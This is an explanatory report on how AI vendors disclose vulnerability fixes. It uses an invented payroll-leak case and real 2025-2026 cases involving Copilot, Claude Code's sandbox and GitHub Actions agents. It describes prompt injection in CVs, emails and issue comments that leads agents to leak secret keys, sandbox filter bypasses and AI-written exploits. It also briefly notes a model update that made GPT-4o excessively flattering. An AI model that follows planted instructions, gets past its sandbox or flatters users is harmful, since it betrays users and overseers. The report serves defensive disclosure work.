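# What AI vendors disclose when they fix a vulnerability, and what they leave out

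## What does it mean to say that an AI vulnerability is fixed?

Companies that build AI products (vendors) regularly learn of weaknesses in them. For example, a chatbot may show one customer's data to another, or hidden text on a web page may make a browsing assistant act against its user. The vendor then changes something and often announces the repair in a sentence or two, saying that the issue is resolved and customers need do nothing. Such a notice leaves out which safeguard failed, why it failed and how the vendor knows the repair works. How much this omission matters depends on what "fixed" means, which for AI products can be several quite different things.

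### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software security, and an invented case helps explain it. A vendor sells an office assistant that searches a firm's documents and answers questions about them. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. One firm's administrator has blocked the assistant from the payroll folder. In March a sales clerk asks what has changed in the department this quarter, and the answer includes three colleagues' new salaries.

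*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared form for reporting problems in AI systems, uses "flaw" for the broadest category: any conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice has a flaw even if no one is attacking it. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit to breach security, but the term is not always used this way. *FLARE-AI* gives "vulnerability" and "hazard" the same core definition, conditions that may lead to an incident, and separates them only by who uses the word. Security professionals say "vulnerability" and safety engineers say "hazard".

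An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. The clerk's answer is an incident, but the vulnerability existed before it and would have existed even if nobody had asked the wrong question. Some official definitions of an incident are narrower. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes one from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, that covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Under that definition, three leaked salaries would probably qualify only as a breach of a law protecting privacy or labour rights.

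A control is a safeguard meant to prevent, detect or limit a harmful event, such as an access rule, a filter or an alert. A control failure is how a control fell short. The control may have been missing, built wrongly, switched off or unable to do its job. Here the control is the vendor's access rule on the payroll folder, which ran whenever the assistant opened a file. But the assistant mostly answers from a search index, a stored copy of the text of every document, and no access rule ran when it used the index.

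The root cause is the technical or organisational condition that let the failure happen and could let it recur. At the invented vendor, the technical cause is that the index stores text without recording who may read it. The organisational cause is that engineers can add a new way of reaching documents without anyone testing it against the access rules.

A fix is a change that the vendor *says* resolves a flaw. A server-side fix is one the vendor makes on its own machines, so customers don't need to install it and can't inspect it. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, says that providers of online services can often patch most customers quickly, while a patch for installed software does nothing until each owner installs it.

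How much people need an advisory, a public notice in which the vendor describes a vulnerability, the affected products and the remedy, depends partly on whether customers must install the fix themselves. A silent fix is one that a vendor ships without publicly saying that it concerns security. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies advise vendors against silent fixes in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), citing CERT/CC's observation that far fewer people install a fix that nobody has described. That particular argument doesn't apply to a server-side fix, which reaches every customer whether or not anyone announces it.

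A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier and short record for one vulnerability, which security teams and scanning tools use to track it. CISA and its partners want vendors to publish CVEs for flaws that their own staff find as well as for those that outsiders report. They also want each record to give the root cause as a code from a standard catalogue of weakness types. The code identifies the kind of mistake, such as a missing permission check, but doesn't explain why the vendor's engineers made it or why their tests missed it.

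### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

Security researchers argued for decades over how much to publish about a flaw and when. People who found flaws had long traded them in secret, according to flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, a blog post by a veteran of the field. CERT/CC began to coordinate reports between finders and vendors in 1988. Some researchers thought it did this poorly, and in 1993 the Bugtraq mailing list gave them a place to post flaws publicly. Full disclosure put pressure on vendors but also helped attackers. Keeping quiet until a fix existed was not safe either, CERT/CC argued in a policy archived in 2001, because other people routinely found and published the same flaws before vendors had had a fair chance to act. The compromise was to report a flaw privately first and publish after a fix or a deadline. Many people called this "responsible disclosure",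 but in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* CERT/CC objects that "responsible" is too vague. Its preferred name, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is now the usual one. International standards now cover the practice, but they have not ended the argument over detail. In *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* CERT/CC still lists whether a vendor may acknowledge a vulnerability without giving any other details among the questions participants have to answer.

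### Six levels of disclosure

Vendors' statements differ so much in content that comparing them requires a scale. The one below was made for this report, and no standards body or vendor uses it. The middle column shows what the invented vendor might publish about its office assistant at each level. Each level also includes what the vendor published in the rows above.

| Level | What the vendor publishes | What the customer can newly answer |
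|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing | No notice. The vendor changes its servers overnight. | Nothing. The customer does not know that there is anything to ask. |
| 2. "Resolved" | "We have resolved an issue in the assistant. You do not need to do anything." | Was something wrong, and does the vendor consider it over? |
| 3. Products, dates and people affected | "From 3 February to 19 March, document search in the business edition gave staff at 41 firms text from restricted folders. Yours was one of them." | Did this touch us, for how long, and whom do we have to tell? |
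| 4. The kind of flaw | "The cause was a missing permission check in our software. The language model worked as designed." | Is this a familiar type of mistake, and might our other products share it? |
| 5. The control that failed, and why | "Access rules ran when the assistant opened a file but not when it searched the index. The index held no permissions, and our release tests did not cover it." | Which safeguard did we wrongly rely on, and what else could fail for the same reason? |
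| 6. Evidence that the repair holds | "Search now drops restricted text before the model receives it. We repeated the clerk's request and 2,000 others against closed folders, and none returned restricted text. An outside firm repeated the test; its report is attached." | Why should we believe that the flaw has gone? |

A vendor can disclose some details of a fix and omit more basic ones. It can publish a CVE that names the kind of flaw but leaves out the dates, or describe its tests at length without explaining what broke. The evidence is also not always public. CISA and its partners recommend that vendors share a fix with the researcher who reported the flaw, so that the researcher can check it. This gives the researcher grounds for confidence, but everyone else still has to rely on the vendor's word.

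For the firm's administrator, the step from level 3 to level 5 probably makes the largest practical difference. At level 3 the administrator can tell the three colleagues what happened, but needs some idea of why the payroll rule did nothing to decide whether to give the assistant access to the personnel files next month.

### Removing the cause or blocking a route

The invented vendor has at least three ways to stop the clerk from seeing salaries. It can add a line to the assistant's system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every request, telling it never to discuss pay. It can filter the assistant's output to delete anything resembling a salary. Or it can rebuild the index so that every stored passage carries the permissions of its folder, and search discards any passage the assistant isn't permitted to read.

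After any of the three fixes, a clerk who repeats the question will very likely no longer see the salaries, and the vendor could reasonably honestly announce that the flaw is "resolved". Only the third fix, rebuilding the index, removes the technical cause. After either of the first two, restricted text still reaches the model, and a clerk who asks about disciplinary warnings may well get them. That would be a variant, a new flaw with the same root cause as one already fixed. Even rebuilding the index leaves the organisational cause in place until the vendor also changes how it tests new features.

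Blocking a route is useful because a vendor can add a filter within hours, while its engineers spend weeks repairing the index. It becomes a problem when the vendor makes no other repair and doesn't disclose this in its announcement. CISA and its partners ask development teams to fix the reported vulnerability and then look for others of the same class, which is hard for a team that has blocked the route without fixing the underlying flaw.

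### Why "fixed" is less definite for a language model

The missing permission check is a flaw in ordinary code. Engineers can find it, correct it and show that restricted text no longer gets through. Code repairs go wrong too, but engineers have a specific defect to correct. Many vulnerabilities in AI products have no such defect, and prompt injection is the clearest example.

In a prompt injection, an AI system wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does.

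SQL injection, the older attack in David C's title, looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to remove the cause by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database can never run the user's text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Developers can train a model to favour its proper instructions, mark which parts are data, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, and thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

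OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a "security update" to Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, an AI system that clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI retrained the model and strengthened the safeguards around it after its own automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. In the same post, the company said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It similarly excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, because they are not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

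Other vendors sometimes make the same distinction. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined disclosure policies at 264 AI vendors and found only 48 that mentioned AI flaws. Five vendors excluded some AI flaws because they could not reproduce them consistently, and two because they had no way to patch them. OpenAI's reward programme for safety problems, opened in March, accepts a prompt injection against its agents only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). That threshold makes sense for behaviour that varies between attempts, though it would be pointless for the missing permission check, which fails every time. It also excludes attacks that work one time in three, which are still flaws.

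Fixing a vulnerability in a model tends to lower the success rate of attacks. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its Claude Opus 4.6 model. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The same attack never worked in a restricted coding environment, so a vendor that tested only there could have called the vulnerability fixed.

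Retraining can also block some attack routes without fixing the cause, much as the salary filter does. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a study in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH retrained one small model in two ways. They trained one version on 7,132 successful attacks and the other on 4,282 produced by a different tool. The version trained on more examples did worse against three attacks that were new to both. In its worst result, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other version. The test was small, and the researchers had chosen those 40 tasks as known weak spots, though the pattern recurred in three of their four set-ups. They attribute it at least partly to the attack tools rewording the same few tricks, so that thousands of examples covered only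 a handful of routes.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, reported by The Decoder in 2026, no injection succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The more pessimistic forecasts may prove too pessimistic for everyday use, but when an assistant reads thousands of strangers' emails, even a low success rate can mean that some attacks regularly succeed.

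With an AI model, the vendor may not even know what caused the problem. Ezell and colleagues recount that when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could only suggest that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial on its own. A vendor that doesn't know the cause cannot reach level 5, even if it wants to be candid.

Ordinary code can still limit what a fooled model can do. David C recommends safeguards outside the model, and passes on the rule that when a model handles text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant summarising a stranger's email would then have no access to the payroll folder, whatever instructions the email contained. The model would be as easy to fool as before, but the limit would hold every time if the engineers had built it correctly. A vendor could describe either this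 repair or retraining as "resolved", but the administrator in the invented case could reasonably reconnect the payroll folder after this repair, and would be wise to keep it disconnected if the vendor had only retrained the model.

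## What have vendors said about recent fixes?

The administrator in the invented case wanted to know which safeguard had failed and whether the fix removed the cause. Six real cases from late 2025 to mid-2026 show how much of this vendors disclosed. This section includes them because they drew attention, so they are not a representative sample. Well-explained fixes rarely make the news, so these cases probably look worse than vendors' usual practice. But they also exclude any silent fix that nobody outside the company noticed.

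### Confidential email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Its chat feature, Copilot Chat, answers questions about a user's emails and files. Employers can put a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" on a message and write a data-loss prevention (DLP) policy that limits what software may do with labelled material. In its documentation, Microsoft describes a DLP policy that keeps items with chosen labels out of Copilot's summaries.

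Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a post on a blog for administrators, includes a test of this control after Microsoft repaired it. The blogger labelled a message about an invented "Project Bunny" as confidential and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal message but could not disclose its content.

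In early 2026 the policy did not work in two folders, Sent Items and Drafts, and Copilot Chat summarised the confidential messages in them despite their labels. Customers first reported this on 21 January. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items, so checking that folder before release looks like an easy test.

Microsoft posted service notice CW1226324 for administrators on 3 February. According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, which draws on a log of the company's alerts, Microsoft first wrote in the notice that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages". An administrator skimming the alerts could take that for a complaint about bad summaries. Reporters saw a plainer version two weeks later. McMahon's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* quotes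 Microsoft as telling administrators that Copilot was incorrectly processing messages with a confidential label. The company gave the root cause as "a code issue".

According to The Stack, Microsoft's engineers identified the code issue and began deploying a patch within three hours of the company logging the problem. The rollout took much longer. On 10 February Microsoft told administrators that the problem dated from 21 January and that the fix was still spreading through its servers. On 18 February the company was contacting "a subset" of affected users. TechInformed (2026) reports that two days later the fix had reached most, but not all, of the affected environments.

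The log shows that the patch was already on its way two weeks before the news site BleepingComputer made the bug widely known. This is evidence against the suggestion in Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* (2026) that Microsoft hurried only after the press took an interest, although the coverage may have sped up the last stage. Office365ITPros later concluded, in *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026), that Microsoft was slow to acknowledge the bug but prompt to fix it. The dates mostly support this. Thirteen days passed between the first customer reports and the notice.

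After the coverage, Microsoft gave several news outlets the same four-sentence statement. It said Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that a user had written and stored in the Drafts and Sent Items folders of desktop Outlook. Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". It also said the behaviour fell short of the intended "Copilot experience", which excludes protected content, and that it had deployed "a configuration update" worldwide for enterprise customers.

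The assurance about access is important and plausible. The messages were the user's own, so someone who asked Copilot to summarise them learned nothing new. This makes the case much milder than the invented one, in which a clerk saw colleagues' salaries. England's National Health Service, whose support site carried the notice, similarly told BBC News that the contents stayed with the people who wrote them and that Copilot had not exposed patient information.

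The claim that data protection policies stayed intact is harder to accept. Customers had set a DLP policy to keep labelled mail away from Copilot, and Copilot summarised the mail anyway. The policy was intact only in the sense that the customers' settings had not changed. Microsoft also blamed code in its notice but described a configuration change in its statement. Both could be true if, for example, engineers used a setting to switch off a faulty component. In that case the faulty code could still be there, and customers can't tell from Microsoft's words whether it removed the cause or only blocked one route.

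TechInformed notes that the public copies of Microsoft's notices also don't disclose when the defect entered the software, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was the date of an update that broke the policy or of the first customer complaint. If the defect had been there since Microsoft introduced the policy, the exposure lasted far longer than a month.

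A Microsoft spokesperson did not answer when asked how many customers the bug had affected, according to the news story *Microsoft says Office bug exposed customers’ confidential emails to Copilot AI*. The Stack asked whether any data had left customers' organisations, but received only Microsoft's general statement, after it had published its story. Office365ITPros called for a post-incident report detailing what happened and why, and wanted to know whether the code issue had always existed or was introduced by a change. Microsoft does not appear to have published such a report, or any later account of the cause. The only evidence it offered that the fix worked was feedback from some affected users.

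### Two holes in Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs programs on a developer's machine. Its sandbox limits what those programs can reach. The sandbox sends all outgoing network connections through a filter, which should allow only sites the user has approved. Anthropic said this would stop Claude from sending sensitive information to an attacker even after a successful prompt injection. David C recommends this kind of safeguard, which sits outside the model and is useful only if it works every time.

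Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported two failures in the network restrictions of Claude Code's sandbox. In the first, an empty list of approved sites should have blocked all network access, according to Anthropic's documentation, but the software treated it as no restriction and allowed every connection. Guan reported this on 21 November 2025, three days after another developer had raised it publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* (2026) credits the discovery to someone other than Guan.

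Anthropic fixed the flaw within days. It fixed the underlying reusable library, sandbox-runtime, on 24 November and shipped the fix in Claude Code two days later. In the release notes for that version, the company described a fix to "proxy DNS resolution", part of how the filter looks up addresses, and did not mention security. A CVE for sandbox-runtime alone, CVE-2025-66479, followed on 2 December with a severity of 1.8 out of 10. When Guan asked for a second CVE naming Claude Code, Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library".

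This is a defensible rule for assigning CVEs, since there was one defect and the identifier belongs to the component that contains it. But it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have told Claude Code's users. Guan's counterexample is a critical flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages. Meta, which created React, published an advisory, and so did Vercel, whose product Next.js is built on it. Claude Code's users got no equivalent advisory. Between 20 October and 26 November, a team that had set the sandbox to block everything was running with the filter effectively off. The team would have learned this from Anthropic only by following a library that, in Guan's view, most Claude Code users had never heard of.

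The second flaw affected users who had approved a group of addresses at once, such as every site under one company's domain. The filter and the operating system read certain malformed addresses differently, so the filter could approve what looked like a permitted site while the operating system connected to another. An attacker who combined this with a prompt injection could have collected access keys and source code from inside the sandbox. Guan dates the flaw from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025 to early April 2026. He advises affected users whose systems held credentials to assume that these could have been stolen at any time in those five and a half months. Neither he nor Anthropic is reported to have found an actual attack.

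Anthropic issued no CVE or advisory for this flaw, and Guan found nothing about it in the release notes. The company gave its account only when journalists asked. SecurityWeek reports the company as saying that its security team had found the flaw itself and put the fix into sandbox-runtime's public code on 27 March. The fix shipped in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan's report arrived on 3 April, so Anthropic closed it as a duplicate of an internal finding. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "anyone can view" the code change.

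Guan told Lyons that he does not dispute this order of events. He objects that people who had relied on the filter never heard about its vulnerability. He argues that users with a broken sandbox wrongly believe they have a boundary, a mistake that users with no sandbox don't make. He thinks vendors can reasonably choose whether to issue CVEs, but must always publish an advisory.

Anthropic deserves credit for finding the second flaw before an outsider reported it, and for releasing the fix within four days of writing it. But its answer about the public code doesn't address Guan's point. Most users don't suspect a problem and can't read the code, so a code change doesn't inform them. Without an advisory, it is also unclear which version first fixed the flaw. Anthropic says 2.1.88 and Guan says 2.1.90, so developers who were running 2.1.88 can't be sure whether they had the fix.

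### Bounties without advisories

Guan published another finding in April 2026, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. It concerned three agents that work with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on software projects: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Copilot Agent from Microsoft-owned GitHub.

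All three agents read text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed code change or a comment on a bug report. They also had access to secret keys. Guan showed that instructions planted in such text could make the agents disclose those keys, sometimes in a public comment. GitHub's agent had the most protection. ThreatCluster's *Comment and Control*, which reproduces Guan's post, lists three safeguards that GitHub added outside the model: a filter on the information available to the agent, a scan for secrets and a network firewall. Guan says he got past all of them.

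The companies communicated mostly with Guan. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic received his report in October 2025 and asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub tokens, which give access to a project's code. After confirming that it could, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and in November it paid him $100. GitHub at first called its flaw a "known issue" and said it could not reproduce the finding, then paid $500 in March. The Next Web says Google's payment was undisclosed, but Guan's post gives it as $1,337.

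The companies said almost nothing to the public. The Next Web found that none of the three had issued a CVE or an advisory. Anthropic did revise the "security considerations" section of its documentation, which new users might read, but developers who had installed the tool months earlier would have little reason to go back to it. Without CVEs, security teams' scanners could not recognise the vulnerable versions. It is also unclear what each company changed. A newer version might resist Guan's attack because the agent no longer has access to the keys, or only because the model now refuses his particular wording.

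The Next Web quotes no reply to the criticism from any of the three companies. It offers its own explanation, that the industry has no established way to disclose prompt injection flaws. A vendor that can't honestly promise a complete fix may not know what to announce, but that doesn't justify saying nothing. The companies could have published advisories telling users which versions put which keys at risk and advising them to replace the keys, without claiming that the model was now safe from injection. Microsoft did publish a CVE for an injection flaw in another Copilot product in March 2026, the same month its subsidiary GitHub paid Guan.

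### Two CVE records compared

The content of a CVE record can vary greatly, as shown by comparing that Microsoft record with a clearer one for AI Assist for Customer, a product of the consulting firm Deloitte.

CISA's *Deloitte AI Assist for Customer unauthenticated RAG corpus read and write* (2026) describes the failure and the repair in one sentence each. Some of the product's internet-facing connections accepted requests without checking who had sent them, so an attacker who knew certain additional parameters could read or add to the collection of documents that the model consults before it answers. On 25 March 2026, the service restricted network access and began to enforce authentication. CISA assigned the standard code for a missing authentication check, recorded no known exploitation and credited Karim El Labban of Zero Tolerance with finding the vulnerability.

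A customer can learn from the record which control was missing and what that exposed. The repair adds the missing check, so it should also stop requests that El Labban never tried. However, the record lists everything before 25 March as affected, which shows when the exposure ended but not when it began. CISA also doesn't give the number of customers affected, explain why Deloitte had left the connections open or describe any test of the repair. It published the record on 10 July, 107 days after the fix.

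Deloitte can't take much credit for the clarity either, because CISA wrote the record. The record cites notices by CISA and Zero Tolerance but no Deloitte page, and it includes neither the company's own explanation nor any response to criticism.

CISA published two companion records on the same day, with the same repair date. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57474* (2026), from the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, concerns configuration details that the product gave to anyone who asked. NVD's *CVE-2026-57475*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, concerns additions outsiders could make to the configuration, which the system never used. On the same version of the severity scale, CISA scored these unused additions at 6.9 and the access to documents at 6.3. Customers have good reason to want the written descriptions as well, because the scores alone make the flaw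 that had no effect look more serious.

Microsoft's record, CVE-2026-26133, has a high severity score and a very short description. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the publication date as 13 March 2026 and Microsoft as the company that assigned the identifier. The entry describes the flaw in one sentence, as "AI command injection" in Copilot that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a severity of 7.1 out of 10 and twenty affected products, including Outlook for Mac and Teams for Android. Deloitte's document flaw scored 4.8 on the same version of the scale. Microsoft knew of no exploitation and thought it less likely to happen. STAR Labs lists no credited researcher, although its data may lag behind Microsoft's.

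A specialist can work out from the scoring codes in these fields that the attacker needed no account, that a user had to take some action, and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. GCVE also lists the version numbers that separate vulnerable apps from repaired ones, which matters because customers have to update apps on phones and computers. But Microsoft doesn't explain in its sentence how the malicious instructions reached Copilot, which safeguard should have stopped them, or what the company changed.

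*PT-2026-24950*, an entry in the security firm Positive Technologies' database, explains that hidden instructions in files or emails could manipulate Copilot's summaries, and that an attacker could use a trusted summary to lead the reader into a harmful action. The entry doesn't list a repaired version, though the GCVE record does, so customers can't rely on outside databases to fill in what a vendor's description leaves out.

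The weakness code in the Copilot record may mislead readers. GCVE lists the flaw as command injection, in which a program fails to neutralise special characters before it runs a command. Programmers know how to fix command injection reliably, but not prompt injection, so a reader who relies on the code could think Microsoft's fix is more dependable than any known fix for prompt injection.

The two records differ partly because a missing identity check and its repair are each easy to state in a sentence, while a prompt injection is harder to describe and its repair harder still. Even so, Microsoft could have mentioned files and emails in half a sentence, as Positive Technologies did.

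A server-side fix doesn't rule out a public record either. CISA published the records for Deloitte's product even though it marked the product as an exclusively hosted service, meaning that customers had nothing to install. Microsoft sometimes does the same. Its advisory for a different Copilot flaw, *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, tells customers that they don't need to take any action.

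### The cases on the six-level scale

The table rates what each vendor published, or in Deloitte's case, what CISA published. Guan's explanations don't count towards a vendor's level. Several vendors partly met a higher level while leaving gaps in a lower one, so the second column shows the highest level each vendor at least partly met.

| Case | Highest level reached | What the vendor published | Main gaps |
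|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot and confidential email | 4, barely | Product, folders, a date and "a code issue" | Number of customers, when the defect began, why the policy failed, test results |
| Claude Code, empty list of sites | 4 for the library, 1 for Claude Code | A CVE for sandbox-runtime; release notes that did not mention security | Any notice to Claude Code's users that their setting had not worked |
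| Claude Code, malformed addresses | 1 at release, 3 in part after press questions | A public code change; later, the date and version of the fix | An advisory, who was affected and for how long, the cause, test results |
| Agents of Anthropic, Google and GitHub | 1 | No advisory or CVE; Anthropic revised its documentation | Affected versions, what failed, what each company changed |
| Deloitte AI Assist (record by CISA) | 5, in part | Missing authentication, what it exposed, the date of the repair | When the exposure began, customers affected, why the check was missing, test results |
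| Copilot, CVE-2026-26133 | 4, in part | "AI command injection", a severity score, products and repaired versions | How the instructions got in, which safeguard failed, what changed, test results |

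## Does withholding the details protect users?

Companies have commercial and legal motives for disclosing as little as most of these vendors did. They can also argue that withholding details protects users, because attackers read advisories too.

### The case for saying little

To exploit a flaw, an attacker needs to know roughly where it is and what goes wrong there, and a detailed advisory supplies both. Customers may take weeks or months to install a fix, and until they do, the details can help someone attack them. The details can also lead attackers to similar flaws. For example, if a vendor announced that its search index ignored folder permissions, a curious employee might well try every other feature that reads the index.

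The argument for withholding details is stronger for AI models than for ordinary software. Retraining rarely stops a prompt injection completely, so the wording that got through may still be useful to attackers after the fix.

Even a short description of a vulnerability can help an attacker a great deal. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, cites a 2024 experiment in which Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent fifteen known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited thirteen of them when it had the CVE descriptions and one when it didn't. Madhavapeddy also mentions a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, that someone first tried to exploit nine hours after the advisory came out, although nobody had published attack code.

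But customers also need details, to judge how urgent an update is or to protect themselves until they can install it. A simple rule is to publish a detail once it would prevent more harm by helping defenders than it would add by helping attackers who would not otherwise have had it. Suppose 1,000 firms still run a vulnerable version. If the detail would lead 200 of them to update in time to avoid a break-in, and would let new attackers into 50 others, the vendor should publish. If it would let new attackers into 500, the vendor should wait. No vendor will have figures this exact, but these are the two quantities it has to estimate.

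Publishing details adds no harm from attackers who already know about the flaw or could work it out from the fix. The vendor also has to weigh each detail separately. Attack code mostly helps attackers, whereas dates, version numbers and the number of customers affected help defenders and give attackers very little. Security concerns therefore don't easily explain why Microsoft didn't disclose how many organisations the Copilot email bug had affected.

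### What older studies found

Two studies of conventional software measured opposite sides of this trade-off. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang combined vulnerability records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that when a flaw became public, the chance that a vendor without a patch would release one at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than closed-source companies.

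*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks on flaws that finders had fully disclosed with attacks on flaws they had reported through more limited channels. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The total volume of attacks did not change, but they came earlier, when fewer users are likely to have installed a fix. The effect was larger when many vulnerabilities came out at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders.

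If that pattern still holds, 2026 is a bad year for full disclosure. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It also mentions outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within a single week, which suggest that hurried patching is causing failures. Defenders can't simply respond to every advisory by updating faster.

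Both studies are observational, and finders don't choose at random which flaws to make public, so differences between the flaws may explain some of the results. The studies are still reasonable evidence that deadlines make vendors act and that publishing details early helps attackers. They are much weaker evidence about a vendor that has already repaired its own servers, because customers have nothing left to install.

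### Silent fixes in public code

Open-source maintainers often fix a flaw without mentioning security, and this is partly deliberate. *FIXSEEKER* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that guidelines for coordinated disclosure recommend keeping any reference to security out of the notes that accompany a code change. The aim is to keep attackers from noticing the flaw before the project discloses it.

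Withholding the details protects users less when the fix itself is public, because anyone can compare the old and new code and see what changed. If the new code adds a check, the old version evidently lacked it. The comparison takes more skill when a vendor distributes only compiled programs, which contain machine instructions rather than readable code, but specialists can do it. Outsiders normally can't make the comparison when the fix is on the vendor's own servers, because they have neither version.

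Software can already identify some security fixes among other code changes. Cheng and colleagues studied 11,900 past security fixes and built a program to do this. They tested it on a collection in which half of the changes were security fixes. It scored 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of fixes it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. The task is harder in real projects, where a much larger share of changes are ordinary. The researchers meant the program for defenders, but attackers could use the same method.

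It isn't clear how common silent fixing is. *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier work's figure that maintainers silently fix more than 50% of open-source vulnerabilities, with either no record or a severely delayed one in the main public databases. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate, because the paper doesn't explain which projects were counted or how long a delay had to be to qualify as severe. The figure also combines fixes that never got a record with fixes that got one late, and an unrecorded fix isn't necessarily silent, since a project may announce it in its own release notes.

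Sun and colleagues also cite an average delay of 77 days before vulnerabilities and their patches appear in the US National Vulnerability Database. In one of their examples, Linux developers published a fix on 22 September 2016, but the CVE record didn't appear until 15 November 2017, nearly fourteen months later. Meanwhile, an attacker who followed the Linux code could have read the fix, while users who relied on vulnerability records would have had no particular reason to update. This kind of silence probably leaves more defenders than attackers unaware of a vulnerability.

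### How far AI has shortened the work

Skilled people used to need some time to work out a flaw from its fix, which gave users time to install the patch. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, built its disclosure policy around that delay. From 2021, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then gave users another 30 days to install the patch before it published the details.

Project Zero no longer believes that the extra 30 days after a patch are worth having. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with language models can now turn a patch into an attack so fast that assuming they need no time is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of their behaviour. She thinks waiting can even put users at risk by giving them "a false sense of secrecy". With AI, Project Zero itself now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found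 a few a year.

Anthropic reported similar abilities in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April 2026 and restricted because of its hacking skill. Anthropic said the model could produce working attacks from vulnerabilities that were known but not yet widely patched, as well as attacks on closed-source software.

Madhavapeddy, who maintains open-source software, says that in August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. Before he examined the proposed fix, he gave an AI agent a rough idea of the problem and pointed it at the code. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent produced a working attack on his own test server in under a minute. He then posted the fix publicly for review without drawing attention to it. About ten minutes later, his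 website began receiving requests that matched the flaw.

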